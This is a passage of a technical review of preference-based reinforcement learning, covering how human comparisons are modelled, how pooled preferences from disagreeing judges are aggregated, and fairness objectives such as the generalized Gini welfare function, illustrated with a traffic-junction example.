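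An agent that knows the advantage of each action can choose the action with the highest advantage, without reinforcement learning. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, goes further and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It links an action's advantage to the probability that the policy takes it, so training on a label that favours one segment makes the actions in that segment more likely relative to those in the other. The method needs no reward model and avoids recalculating optimal values after every update, but it leaves no explicit reward to inspect, or to reuse after the junction gets its extra lane.

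### Changing how people judge

Another option is to keep the formula and change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this, mostly with the same delivery map.

First, they showed each segment with its partial return or regret. This only tested whether people can be influenced, since a real system would not know the true reward. They then trained other participants to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", with feedback on practice pairs. In a third experiment, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage judging by partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage judging by regret.

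The table shows how often people preferred the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret. The first figure in each cell is for a control group, and the second is for a group that the researchers tried to steer towards judging by that measure.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
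| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four control groups, the labels matched regret more often than partial return. This supports the 2022 result with new participants, although three of the four groups judged the same delivery game.

People could learn to judge by partial return, but they didn't find it very convincing. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants rated the partial-return rule 4.2 on average and the regret rule 6.3. But regret was harder to apply in an unfamiliar game. People who learned to calculate it and then judged a game about a spaceship found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and their labels matched regret no more often than the control group's. They had less room to improve, since the control group's labels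 already matched regret 73% of the time.

Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In another version of the delivery game, tunnels moved the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. In that version, asking about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 66% to 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the changes improved the learned policies, but labels that fit the assumed formula more closely are not always more useful. Training people to use partial return produced worse policies when the algorithm also assumed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data contained too few of the early endings needed to determine the zero point. When they added 50 suitable pairs with computer-generated labels, the policies improved.

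The experiments on training and wording are small. Each person supplied about 50 labels, and the statistical tests treated these as independent, so one or two unusual people could have strongly influenced the results. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the main experiment on wording. The large effects of displaying the numbers are more reliable than the small differences between questions.

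### Fairness now and expectations about later

These findings make it harder to tell what a judge thinks is fair. At the junction, segments A (9 and 1) and B (4 and 4) start with the same long queues, so the value at the start cancels out. Suppose a judge cares only about the total number of cars, but sees that the queue A leaves on road 2 will later block a side street and hold up four more cars. The judge scores A at 10 − 4 = 6 and B at 8, and picks B 88% of the time.

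An algorithm that assumes partial return would have to attribute this choice to what happened inside the segments. It might wrongly infer that the judge values an even split, or that a car on road 2 is worth more than a car on road 1.

The opposite mistake can happen when a judge who cares about evenness picks A because they assume road 2 will get the next long green light. The label then counts as support for a lopsided result. If the trained controller favours road 1 every time, it will have learned from this judge to do something the judge considers unfair. Another judge with the same idea of fairness might pick B because they don't trust the controller to take turns. The two judges' labels conflict because they expect different things to happen, and averaging the labels would hide this.

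*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a formula that can represent such expectations because it scores a segment by the reward so far plus the reward the judge anticipates from the final state. Leaving out the anticipated reward can turn a means into an end. The judge who wanted to keep the side street clear cared about a short queue on road 2 only for that reason, but a learned reward might still be higher for a short queue after the city has closed the side street.

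Using regret solves only part of this problem, because it measures every decision against the best policy for a single reward. Residents of the two roads may disagree about which policy is best, so the same green light can have no regret for one resident and a great deal for another. The 2022 study does not address this. Knox and colleagues call it "convenient-but-flawed" to assume that different people's preferences can simply be combined, and warn that vulnerable and marginalised communities need adequate representation.

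The design of the questions also has some influence on judges' answers. Asking which segment has better immediate outcomes could discourage judges from considering who will wait next, while asking which shows better decisions encourages them to guess who that will be. Showing several changes of the lights would reduce the guessing, but each comparison would take longer.

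## One reward model for people who disagree

Judges can interpret a question the same way, expect the same things to happen next, and still disagree about which segment is better. The usual training procedure fits a single reward model to all their answers, as if one person had answered every query. The fitted reward can then be higher for an outcome that most judges slightly prefer than for one that the rest strongly prefer.

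### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer outcome A to outcome B by 3 units of utility, while 40% prefer B by 10. Each person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Share of people | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 60% | 3 | 95.3% |
| Strong minority | 40% | −10 | 0.005% |
| Everyone | 100% | −2.2 on average | 57.2% |

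A wins about 57% of the pooled comparisons. With enough answers, the fitted reward puts A ahead by

$$\log\frac{0.572}{0.428} \approx 0.29,$$

so the agent learns to produce A, although B is better by 2.2 units on average.

How strongly the minority prefers B has almost no effect on A's lead. The lead would be 0.37 if they preferred B by 3 units, and it is 0.29 at 10 units. Raising the preference to 1,000 units would change nothing further, because at 10 they already choose B practically every time.

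Pooling works much better when everyone is less certain. If we divide both preferences by ten, to 0.3 and 1, A wins only 45% of comparisons and the fitted reward favours B by 0.19, close to the true average of 0.22. This happens because the chance of choosing an option rises almost linearly with the difference in utility when that difference is small, so the pooled win rate nearly reflects average utility. The chance levels off as the difference grows, which brings the win rate closer to the share of people who prefer that option.

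### Pooled answers and the Borda count

With more than two options, the outcome also depends on what else the judges compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects the answers is missing from the reward model's input. They call this hidden context, and the judge's identity is one example. They proved that pooled preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $a$ to $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is

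$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options. The reason is visible in the equation that the best-fitting reward $\hat u$ must satisfy. Without a penalty on large rewards, it is

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c))}} = \sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c) \quad\text{for every option } a.$$

The left side adds up the predicted chances that $a$ beats each other option, and the right side adds up the actual chances. The fit has to match each option's overall win rate, but it can be wrong about individual pairs.

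In the junction example, suppose 60% of judges live on road 1 and 40% on road 2, and each judge picks the segment that lets more cars through on their own road. Suppose also that a segment C lets 3 cars through on each road, which makes it worse than B for everybody.

| | Cars through (road 1, road 2) | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 9, 1 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
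| Segment B | 4, 4 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Segment C | 3, 3 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Segment B has the highest average, so the fitted reward puts it about 0.31 above A. The fitted reward predicts that A will beat B in 42% of comparisons, but A actually wins 60%. Without C in the data, A would have had the higher reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as happens to A here.

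So pooling does not always favour the majority. Here it produces the more even outcome, but only because the data include a segment that nobody wants, which is a poor basis for deciding who waits.

Judges can also exploit the rule. If the residents of road 1 pretend to prefer C to B, then B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges may have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

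The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score. The systems described so far meet these conditions only roughly. Many choose pairs on which their reward networks disagree. They also build each segment's score from the rewards of its steps, and the available segments change as the policy learns. The Borda count is therefore a guide to how PbRL combines preferences, and is exact only under the theorem's assumptions.

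Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the pooled ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Random misjudgements might meet these conditions, but conflicting interests generally do not, because the people who gain from A are the same people who lose from B.

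A method that sees only the pairs and the answers cannot always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking, then averages the percentiles. This gives extreme preferences less weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could be harmful but could also help, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

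Their example of harm is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled preferences would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. That would save most users a little reading but could leave the others without information they need to afford university.

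### Evidence from chatbots

Most experiments on pooled preferences use language models, with whole responses in place of trajectory segments. Researchers usually call this version of the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These experiments can show how a reward model combines conflicting preferences, but they provide little evidence about rewards that build up over many steps.

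Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. They tested the reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. The hidden context here was the question the judges had been asked, so the same problem can arise even if every judge has the same values.

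Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range tends to be wide for responses where the hidden context matters. The system can then rank responses cautiously, using a score near the bottom of each range. One version of this method reduced the share of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't need a record of which question each judge answered, but it doesn't recover the separate preferences behind the disagreement.

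### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the result can be for the average person. They scaled everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and assumed that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same rationality coefficient, $\beta$.

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the utility they could have had.

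If each person answers only one query, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. The proof builds a population in which the best option is impossible to find. To see how, let $\beta$ be 4.6, which means that someone picks their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of people value option $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while 81% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison in the pooled data is then a coin toss. Option $a$ looks just like the others, although its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. The ratio is about 2.3, close to the theoretical limit of 2.34.

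More answers per person could help, because a method might detect that some people always choose $a$. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any voting rule that rarely picks an option that loses to every other option head-to-head, which includes most respectable voting rules.

They then compared RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy, without fitting a reward model. The results depend on whether the trained policy must stay close to a starting policy, as developers of language models usually require.

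| Method | Free to choose any policy | Must stay close to a starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ for large $\beta$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the data and the final choice. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular option $c$, but the starting policy almost never produces $c$. The reward model fits the comparisons with $c$ well but can rank $a$ and $b$ wrongly, and these are the only options the policy can realistically choose between. If the two options in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no limit.

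The middle column is more relevant to a robot trained from scratch, because the robot has no starting policy to stay close to. Even there, the analysis covers only a choice among fixed options in one situation, not learning rewards for a sequence of actions.

These are worst cases, so a better guarantee does not always mean a better result. If we count each person's less preferred outcome as 0, the 60/40 example gives average utilities of 1.8 for A and 4 for B, a ratio of 2.2. Nash learning would also choose A, since A wins most comparisons and there is no third option. An average can also be high while some people get nothing. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness for later work.

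### Separate groups and the worst-off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the group that pooling serves worst. They divide the judges into groups, where group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the population and has its own reward. Their impossibility result sets a minimum for the alignment gap, which is how much a group loses under the pooled policy compared with a policy trained for that group alone:

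$$\text{gap} \geq K\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u)).$$

The term $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, so the minimum rises for groups that are smaller or more unusual. The number $K$ is the same for every group. It depends on the reward's features and the policy, and it shrinks as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy grows.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and one group that is clearly the most distinctive. It also assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly, which was not possible for the three junction segments. The last step of the algebra squares an earlier bound but mistakenly leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared. The gap is still positive after correction, but the formula overstates the gap's guaranteed size.

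If two groups have different ideal policies, any single policy must fall short for at least one of them, however it is trained. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, and it is more useful to ask how to divide the shortfall between the groups.

MaxMin-RLHF answers it in two stages. It begins by learning a separate reward model for each group, without being told who belongs where:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives their answers the highest probability.
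2. Retrain each reward model on the answers of the people assigned to it.
3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

This is a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It needs a record of who gave each answer, and the designer must choose the number of groups. The policy $\pi$ then maximises the expected reward of whichever group is worst off, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

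$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb E_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise that reward. The groups consist of judges, so this is fairness among the people whose answers train the policy. The same rule could be applied to the people a policy affects. The generalized Gini welfare function is a less extreme version that gives everyone some weight.

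In the 60/40 example, the best policy under this objective depends on where we set each group's zero of utility, which comparisons do not reveal. If we ignore the penalty and count each group's less preferred outcome as 0, a policy that chooses A with probability $q$ gives the majority an expected utility of $3q$ and the minority $10(1-q)$. The worse-off group does best when these are equal, at $q = 10/13$, so the policy chooses A about 77% of the time. If we instead set each group's average over the two outcomes to 0, the best $q$ is 50%. Neither policy maximises average utility, which requires always choosing B.

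### Testing the max-min policy

In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was fairly easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both preferences.

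The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the part of the judges. One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less and less well as the groups became more unequal:

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
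|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

With groups split 2:1, the single reward model already did no better than chance for the smaller group. When Chakraborty and colleagues learned two reward models from groups of equal size, the algorithm had assigned everyone to the correct group by its fourth round.

They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. The next table shows how often the new answers won when judged by the preferences of the worse-served group.

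| Conflicting preferences | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or specialist | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise or thorough | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The max-min policy did best in each case, but its lead over the balanced pooled policy was only 1 to 6 points, and the test used just 50 prompts. Its lead was larger in the comparison with 10:1 data, partly because that data was unequal. No answer can be both suitable for a young child and suitable only for a specialist, so wins for both groups may partly reflect a general improvement in quality.

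Chakraborty and colleagues included one navigation task, in which a vehicle distributes goods to two groups in a small grid world. A policy trained for one group drives to that group, while the max-min policy takes a route that serves both. This task is much closer to the junction than a chatbot is, but they show only a few example routes as an illustration.

A smaller study, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), also found an advantage in modelling groups of raters separately. It simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, with a gap of 15.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups. Separate models for three clusters of raters raised accuracy to 67.9% and reduced the gap to 9.6 points.

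Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a majority that dominated the training, but this is hard to accept because they divided the raters into three equal groups of 20. The pooled model also did worse than guessing overall, so the problem may have been a poor fit. They did not train a policy. The study is some evidence that separate models can fit conflicting raters better, but it provides little evidence about what happens to minorities.

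### Disagreement as unreliability

Other methods assume that there is one correct ranking and that some judges are bad at reporting it. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, have everyone in a crowd judge the same pairs, then estimate how reliable each person is from the pattern of agreement. If people make independent mistakes, accurate judges will agree with one another more often than with someone who guesses. The method calculates the covariance between every two judges' answers and takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, which gives a weight $v_i$ to each judge. If $f_i$ is 1 when judge $i$ prefers the first segment and −1 otherwise, the crowd's label is

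$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big).$$

The method doesn't need anyone to supply correct answers, but it assumes that most of the crowd shares the same reward. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom made errors on 15% to 40% of pairs, the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority about 90% of the time, usually by less than 4 percentage points. When the crowd's members varied a lot in accuracy, agents trained on the weighted labels still did better on all three robot tasks than agents trained on the majority labels. The agents' results were closer when the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate.

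In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each expert a separate rationality coefficient, called a trust value, which the system learns together with the reward. An expert who agrees with the learned reward gets a positive value, one who guesses gets a value near zero, and one who consistently disagrees gets a negative value, which reverses their answers. The method doesn't need several people to judge the same pair.

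The reversal can help a lot when the expert really is giving wrong answers. In a simulated sweeping task with three reliable experts and one who tended to give the opposite answer, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three guessing experts with an adversarial one raised the return from 263 to 533, because consistently wrong answers contain information, unlike guesses.

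The predictions depend only on the product of trust and reward, so reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves them unchanged. The labels therefore fit equally well whether three experts are right and one is wrong or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so that the larger group of experts determines the direction of the first update.

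The method found the intended reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, but never with one reliable expert and three adversaries. In both cases it fit the preferences of the three who agreed. The results differed only because the researchers defined the majority's preferences as correct in the first case and the minority's as correct in the second.

### Error or a different interest

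Treating disagreement as unreliability makes most sense when everyone has the same clear task. If judges are asked which robot walks better, someone who consistently picks the one that falls over has probably misunderstood the question or mixed up the buttons. Giving such people their own reward model would waste data. Under a max-min objective it could do more harm, because a small group of careless or malicious judges could become the worst-off group and pull the policy towards what they appear to want.

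Treating disagreement as real makes most sense when the judges have different stakes in the result. At the junction, the residents of road 2 might consistently oppose the majority and receive a negative trust value, so that their answers would count as votes for road 1. In the 60/40 example, reversing the minority's answers would raise A's share from 57% to 97%. A simple pooled model at least counts the minority's preferences in the right direction.

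The two approaches overlap in practice, since Chhan and colleagues also used their weights to look for minorities. They simulated a crowd of 150 in which 110 people wanted a Hopper robot to move forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. The weights split into two clusters that matched these groups fairly well, and combining the answers within each cluster gave labels with errors of about 1% or less. The clusters disappeared after the robot trained longer, because it also jumped higher in the runs where it went further, so both groups preferred the same runs. A method can therefore find a disagreement only if people have to choose between the things they disagree about when they compare clips.

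Researchers can learn more by recording who gave each answer. Asking the same person about the same pair again helps to separate guesses from firm opinions, and a pattern across many pairs may reveal a group with a shared aim. Researchers can then train one reward model per teacher or per group. To establish whether a consistent dissenter is mistaken, malicious or affected differently, they still need information from outside the labels, such as where the person lives, what they thought the question meant or why they chose as they did.

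The labels also don't determine how strongly one person feels compared with another. In the 60/40 example, the minority might prefer B by 10 units and have a rationality coefficient of 1, or prefer it by only 2 units but judge more consistently, with a coefficient of 5. Both descriptions predict exactly the same answers, but B is better on average by 2.2 units under the first, while A is better by 1 unit under the second.

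## Fair policies when the rewards are known

Even if we knew how much each person gained or lost from every outcome, we would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, study this decision separately from the problem of finding out what people want. Their agent receives a known reward for each user at every step. Adding up each user's rewards over a run gives a return vector, such as (9, 1) for junction segment A.

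An ordinary algorithm could maximise the sum of the entries, but the policy with the highest sum may neglect someone. Listing every Pareto-optimal policy is impractical, because there can be exponentially many and the traffic lights can follow only one. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer therefore begin with three principles for choosing a fair policy.

### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Efficiency requires a fair outcome to be Pareto-optimal, so letting 4 cars through on each road is better than letting 3 through on each. Impartiality requires equal treatment of users who are alike in the relevant respects, so (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. This assumes that the two roads have equal claims, which would not be true at a junction where one road leads to a hospital.

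The Pigou-Dalton principle, which comes from welfare economics, concerns transfers. Taking something from a better-off user and giving it to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. If $v_i > v_j$ and $0 < \epsilon < v_i - v_j$, then

$$v - \epsilon e_i + \epsilon e_j \quad\text{is better than}\quad v,$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Moving one car's worth of green light from road 1 to road 2 turns (9, 1) into (8, 2), which is better, and (5, 5) is better still.

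The three principles do not determine whether segment A (9 and 1) is better than segment B (4 and 4). B is more even, but it moves two fewer cars, so no series of transfers turns one into the other. To rank them, we need a rule for how many cars to give up for a more even split.

### The generalized Gini welfare function

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer use the generalized Gini welfare function (GGF), which the economist John Weymark described in 1981. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum:

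$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_D > 0.$$

Here $D$ is the number of users and $v_1^{\uparrow}$ is the return of the worst-off user, who gets the largest weight. With weights of 1 and ½, the two segments score

$$\mathrm{GGF}(9,1) = 1\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 9 = 5.5, \qquad \mathrm{GGF}(4,4) = 1\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot 4 = 6.$$

B now comes first, although A moves more cars in total.

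The GGF satisfies all three principles. Every weight is positive, so a gain for anyone raises the score. Sorting removes any information about which user has which return. Because the weights decrease, moving one car from the road with 9 to the road with 1 subtracts half a point and adds a full point, so the score rises.

The principles do not determine the weights, though. If we keep the worse-served road's weight at 1, A wins when the other road's weight is above 0.6 and B wins when it is below. Choosing 0.7 instead of 0.5 therefore changes the decision from B to A without violating any of the principles.

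Several familiar rules are limiting cases of the GGF. As the weights become equal, the GGF approaches the ordinary average. If all the weight goes to the worst-off user, it becomes the max-min rule that Chakraborty and colleagues applied to groups of judges. This rule treats (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equally good, so it fails the efficiency principle. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the result is leximin, which compares the worst-off users first and the second worst-off only to break a tie. Leximin is efficient, but Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out a debatable consequence. Leximin ranks an outcome in which everyone gets 1 above an outcome in which one person gets 0 and everyone else gets 100.

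### Training a policy on the GGF

Let $J_i(\pi_\theta)$ be user $i$'s expected return under a policy with parameters $\theta$. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer compute an ordinary policy gradient for each user's return and combine the results:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{GGF}_w(J(\pi_\theta)) = \sum_{i} w_{\sigma(i)}\, \nabla_\theta J_i(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is user $i$'s current rank, counting from the worst off. Each update has three steps:

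1. Estimate every user's expected return, by averaging a neural network's predictions over stored starting states.
2. Rank the users by these estimates.
3. Change the policy in the direction given by the weighted sum of the users' gradients.

While road 2 has the lower return, raising that return counts twice as much as raising road 1's by the same amount. If road 2 overtakes road 1, the weights swap. A max-min update would ignore road 1 until then.

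They added this gradient to two existing algorithms, A2C and PPO. They also adapted DQN, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. Their version, GGF-DQN, predicts a vector of returns for each action and picks the action whose vector has the highest GGF.

The best policy may have to make random choices. Suppose the only options are A and its mirror image. Always choosing the same one gives a GGF of 5.5, but choosing each with 50% probability gives both roads 5 cars on average, for a GGF of 7.5. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that, when the GGF applies to expected returns, there is always an optimal policy whose random choices depend only on the current state.

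With discounted rewards, the best policy can also depend on where the run starts. An agent partway through a run might then do better, by the same welfare function, if it recalculated from its current state and switched policies. This can't happen with long-run average rewards if the agent can get between any two states it might keep returning to.

### Three tests and a mixed replication

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer tested the method on three simulated tasks:

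| Task | Users | Reward for each user | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat | 2 species | Population density | 50 |
| Controlling traffic lights at one junction | 4 directions | Minus the total waiting time | 50 |
| Sharing a data centre's network | 16 computers | Bandwidth, less a penalty for queues | 20 |

The weights halved from each user to the next, so the worst-off user always had at least half of the total weight. In all three tasks, the GGF versions had higher GGF scores and more even returns than the ordinary algorithms, but usually lower totals. The higher scores are expected because these versions were trained on the GGF. The more even returns are more informative because the researchers measured evenness separately, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

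At the junction, GGF-PPO had the best GGF score of the six algorithms. A fixed light cycle did worst, even though the researchers had tuned its timing over many simulations, so fixed turns are not necessarily fair when traffic is uneven. However, the reward adds up the waiting times of all the cars from one direction, so a busy road can count as worse off than a quiet one even if each driver waits equally long. The experiment therefore tests fairness between roads more than between drivers.

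A fair policy can perform almost as well on average as an ordinary one. In Weng's earlier test at a similar junction, the average waiting time was 420.72 time steps with ordinary DQN and 427.05 with a version trained on the GGF. The average wait was 1.5% longer with the GGF version, but waiting times were distributed much more evenly across the lanes.

A later experiment had less consistent results. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) used the 2020 algorithms as baselines in a grid world with four patches of crops that regrow after harvesting. The next table shows the average reward from all crops together, from the least-harvested crop and from the most-harvested one.

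| Algorithm | Total | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| GGF-PPO | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| GGF-A2C | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 |
| GGF-DQN | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

GGF-PPO gave up 31% of the total and harvested every crop. The other two GGF versions still got nearly all their reward from one crop, so an algorithm can train on a fair objective and still fail to find a fair policy. Each row averages only five training runs, but GGF-A2C's failure is hard to attribute to chance because its lowest crop stayed at zero with almost no variation.

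### No fixed step reward gives the same ranking

A short proof shows that the GGF cannot be turned into an ordinary reward if each step has a fixed reward. Such a conversion would have let standard algorithms maximise the GGF and a standard reward model learn it.

Suppose step $x$ lets one car through on road 1, for a reward vector of (1, 0), and step $y$ lets one through on road 2, for (0, 1). With weights of 1 and ½, the possible two-step segments score as follows:

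| Segment | Return vector | GGF |
|---|---|---|
| $xx$ | (2, 0) | 1 |
| $yy$ | (0, 2) | 1 |
| $xy$ | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

Now suppose that some scalar reward $r$ gives the same ranking when we add it up. Since $xy$ ranks above $xx$,

$$r(x) + r(y) > r(x) + r(x), \quad\text{so}\quad r(y) > r(x).$$

Since $xy$ also ranks above $yy$,

$$r(x) + r(y) > r(y) + r(y), \quad\text{so}\quad r(x) > r(y).$$

They cannot both be true, so no such reward exists. The same contradiction arises for any decreasing weights in the GGF. Discounting the scalar reward does not remove it, because $xy$ differs from $xx$ only in the second step and from $yy$ only in the first.

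A larger neural network doesn't help either. As long as $x$ gives the network the same input every time it occurs, and so does $y$, a reward model of the 2017 kind must predict that at least one of the lopsided segments will tie with or beat the even one. The problem extends well beyond this example, since *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that scalar rewards based on the current state and action can't express most tasks with several objectives.

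### Adding past rewards to the state

The proof fails if the reward for a step can depend on what has already happened. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) do this by adding a running total of each user's rewards, $R$, to the state. They then reward each step by how much it raises welfare:

$$\tilde r\big((s,R),a\big) = \phi\big(R + r(s,a)\big) - \phi(R),$$

where $\phi$ is the welfare function and $r(s,a)$ is the reward vector for the step. When we add up these rewards over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare of the starting point. In the two-step example, $x$ earns 0.5 as the first step. A second $x$ earns another 0.5, but $y$ earns 1, so $xy$ beats $xx$ by 1.5 to 1.

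Ignoring the past can lead to the wrong choice even if the agent uses a fair welfare function for the future. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with GGF weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5):

| Choice | GGF of future rewards only | Final totals | GGF of final totals |
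|---|---|---|---|
| Add (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Add (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent that considers only the future would split the next reward evenly and leave the earlier imbalance in place.

This approach requires a separate reward for each user at every step, and it adds one number per user to the state. The designer must also decide when the running totals start. A junction controller that resets them every hour could favour road 1 at the end of each hour without ever making up for it.

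### Using suitable linear weights

Another approach is to use a fixed reward under which the fair policy is among the best. This may be enough to train a policy, even if the reward doesn't rank every segment correctly. If $x$ and $y$ each earn 1 point, then $xx$, $yy$ and $xy$ all score 2, so $xy$ is optimal, though tied.

Siddique, Li and Cao generalise this. They state that for a concave, piecewise-linear welfare function such as the GGF, some policy that maximises welfare also maximises a weighted sum of the users' expected returns. A designer could therefore learn the best policy for each of many sets of weights and look for the fairest among them.

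The result depends on allowing random choices. Suppose the controller can choose A, its mirror image or B, but must always make the same choice. B has the highest GGF, but it isn't optimal under any fixed weights for the two roads. If the controller can choose randomly between A and its mirror image, it can give each road 5 cars on average. That policy has a higher GGF than B and is also optimal under equal weights. The published proof has a gap, because it finds a best policy for each possible ordering of the users without showing that one policy suits all the orderings. The conclusion still holds when random choices are allowed, because they make the set of achievable average returns convex.

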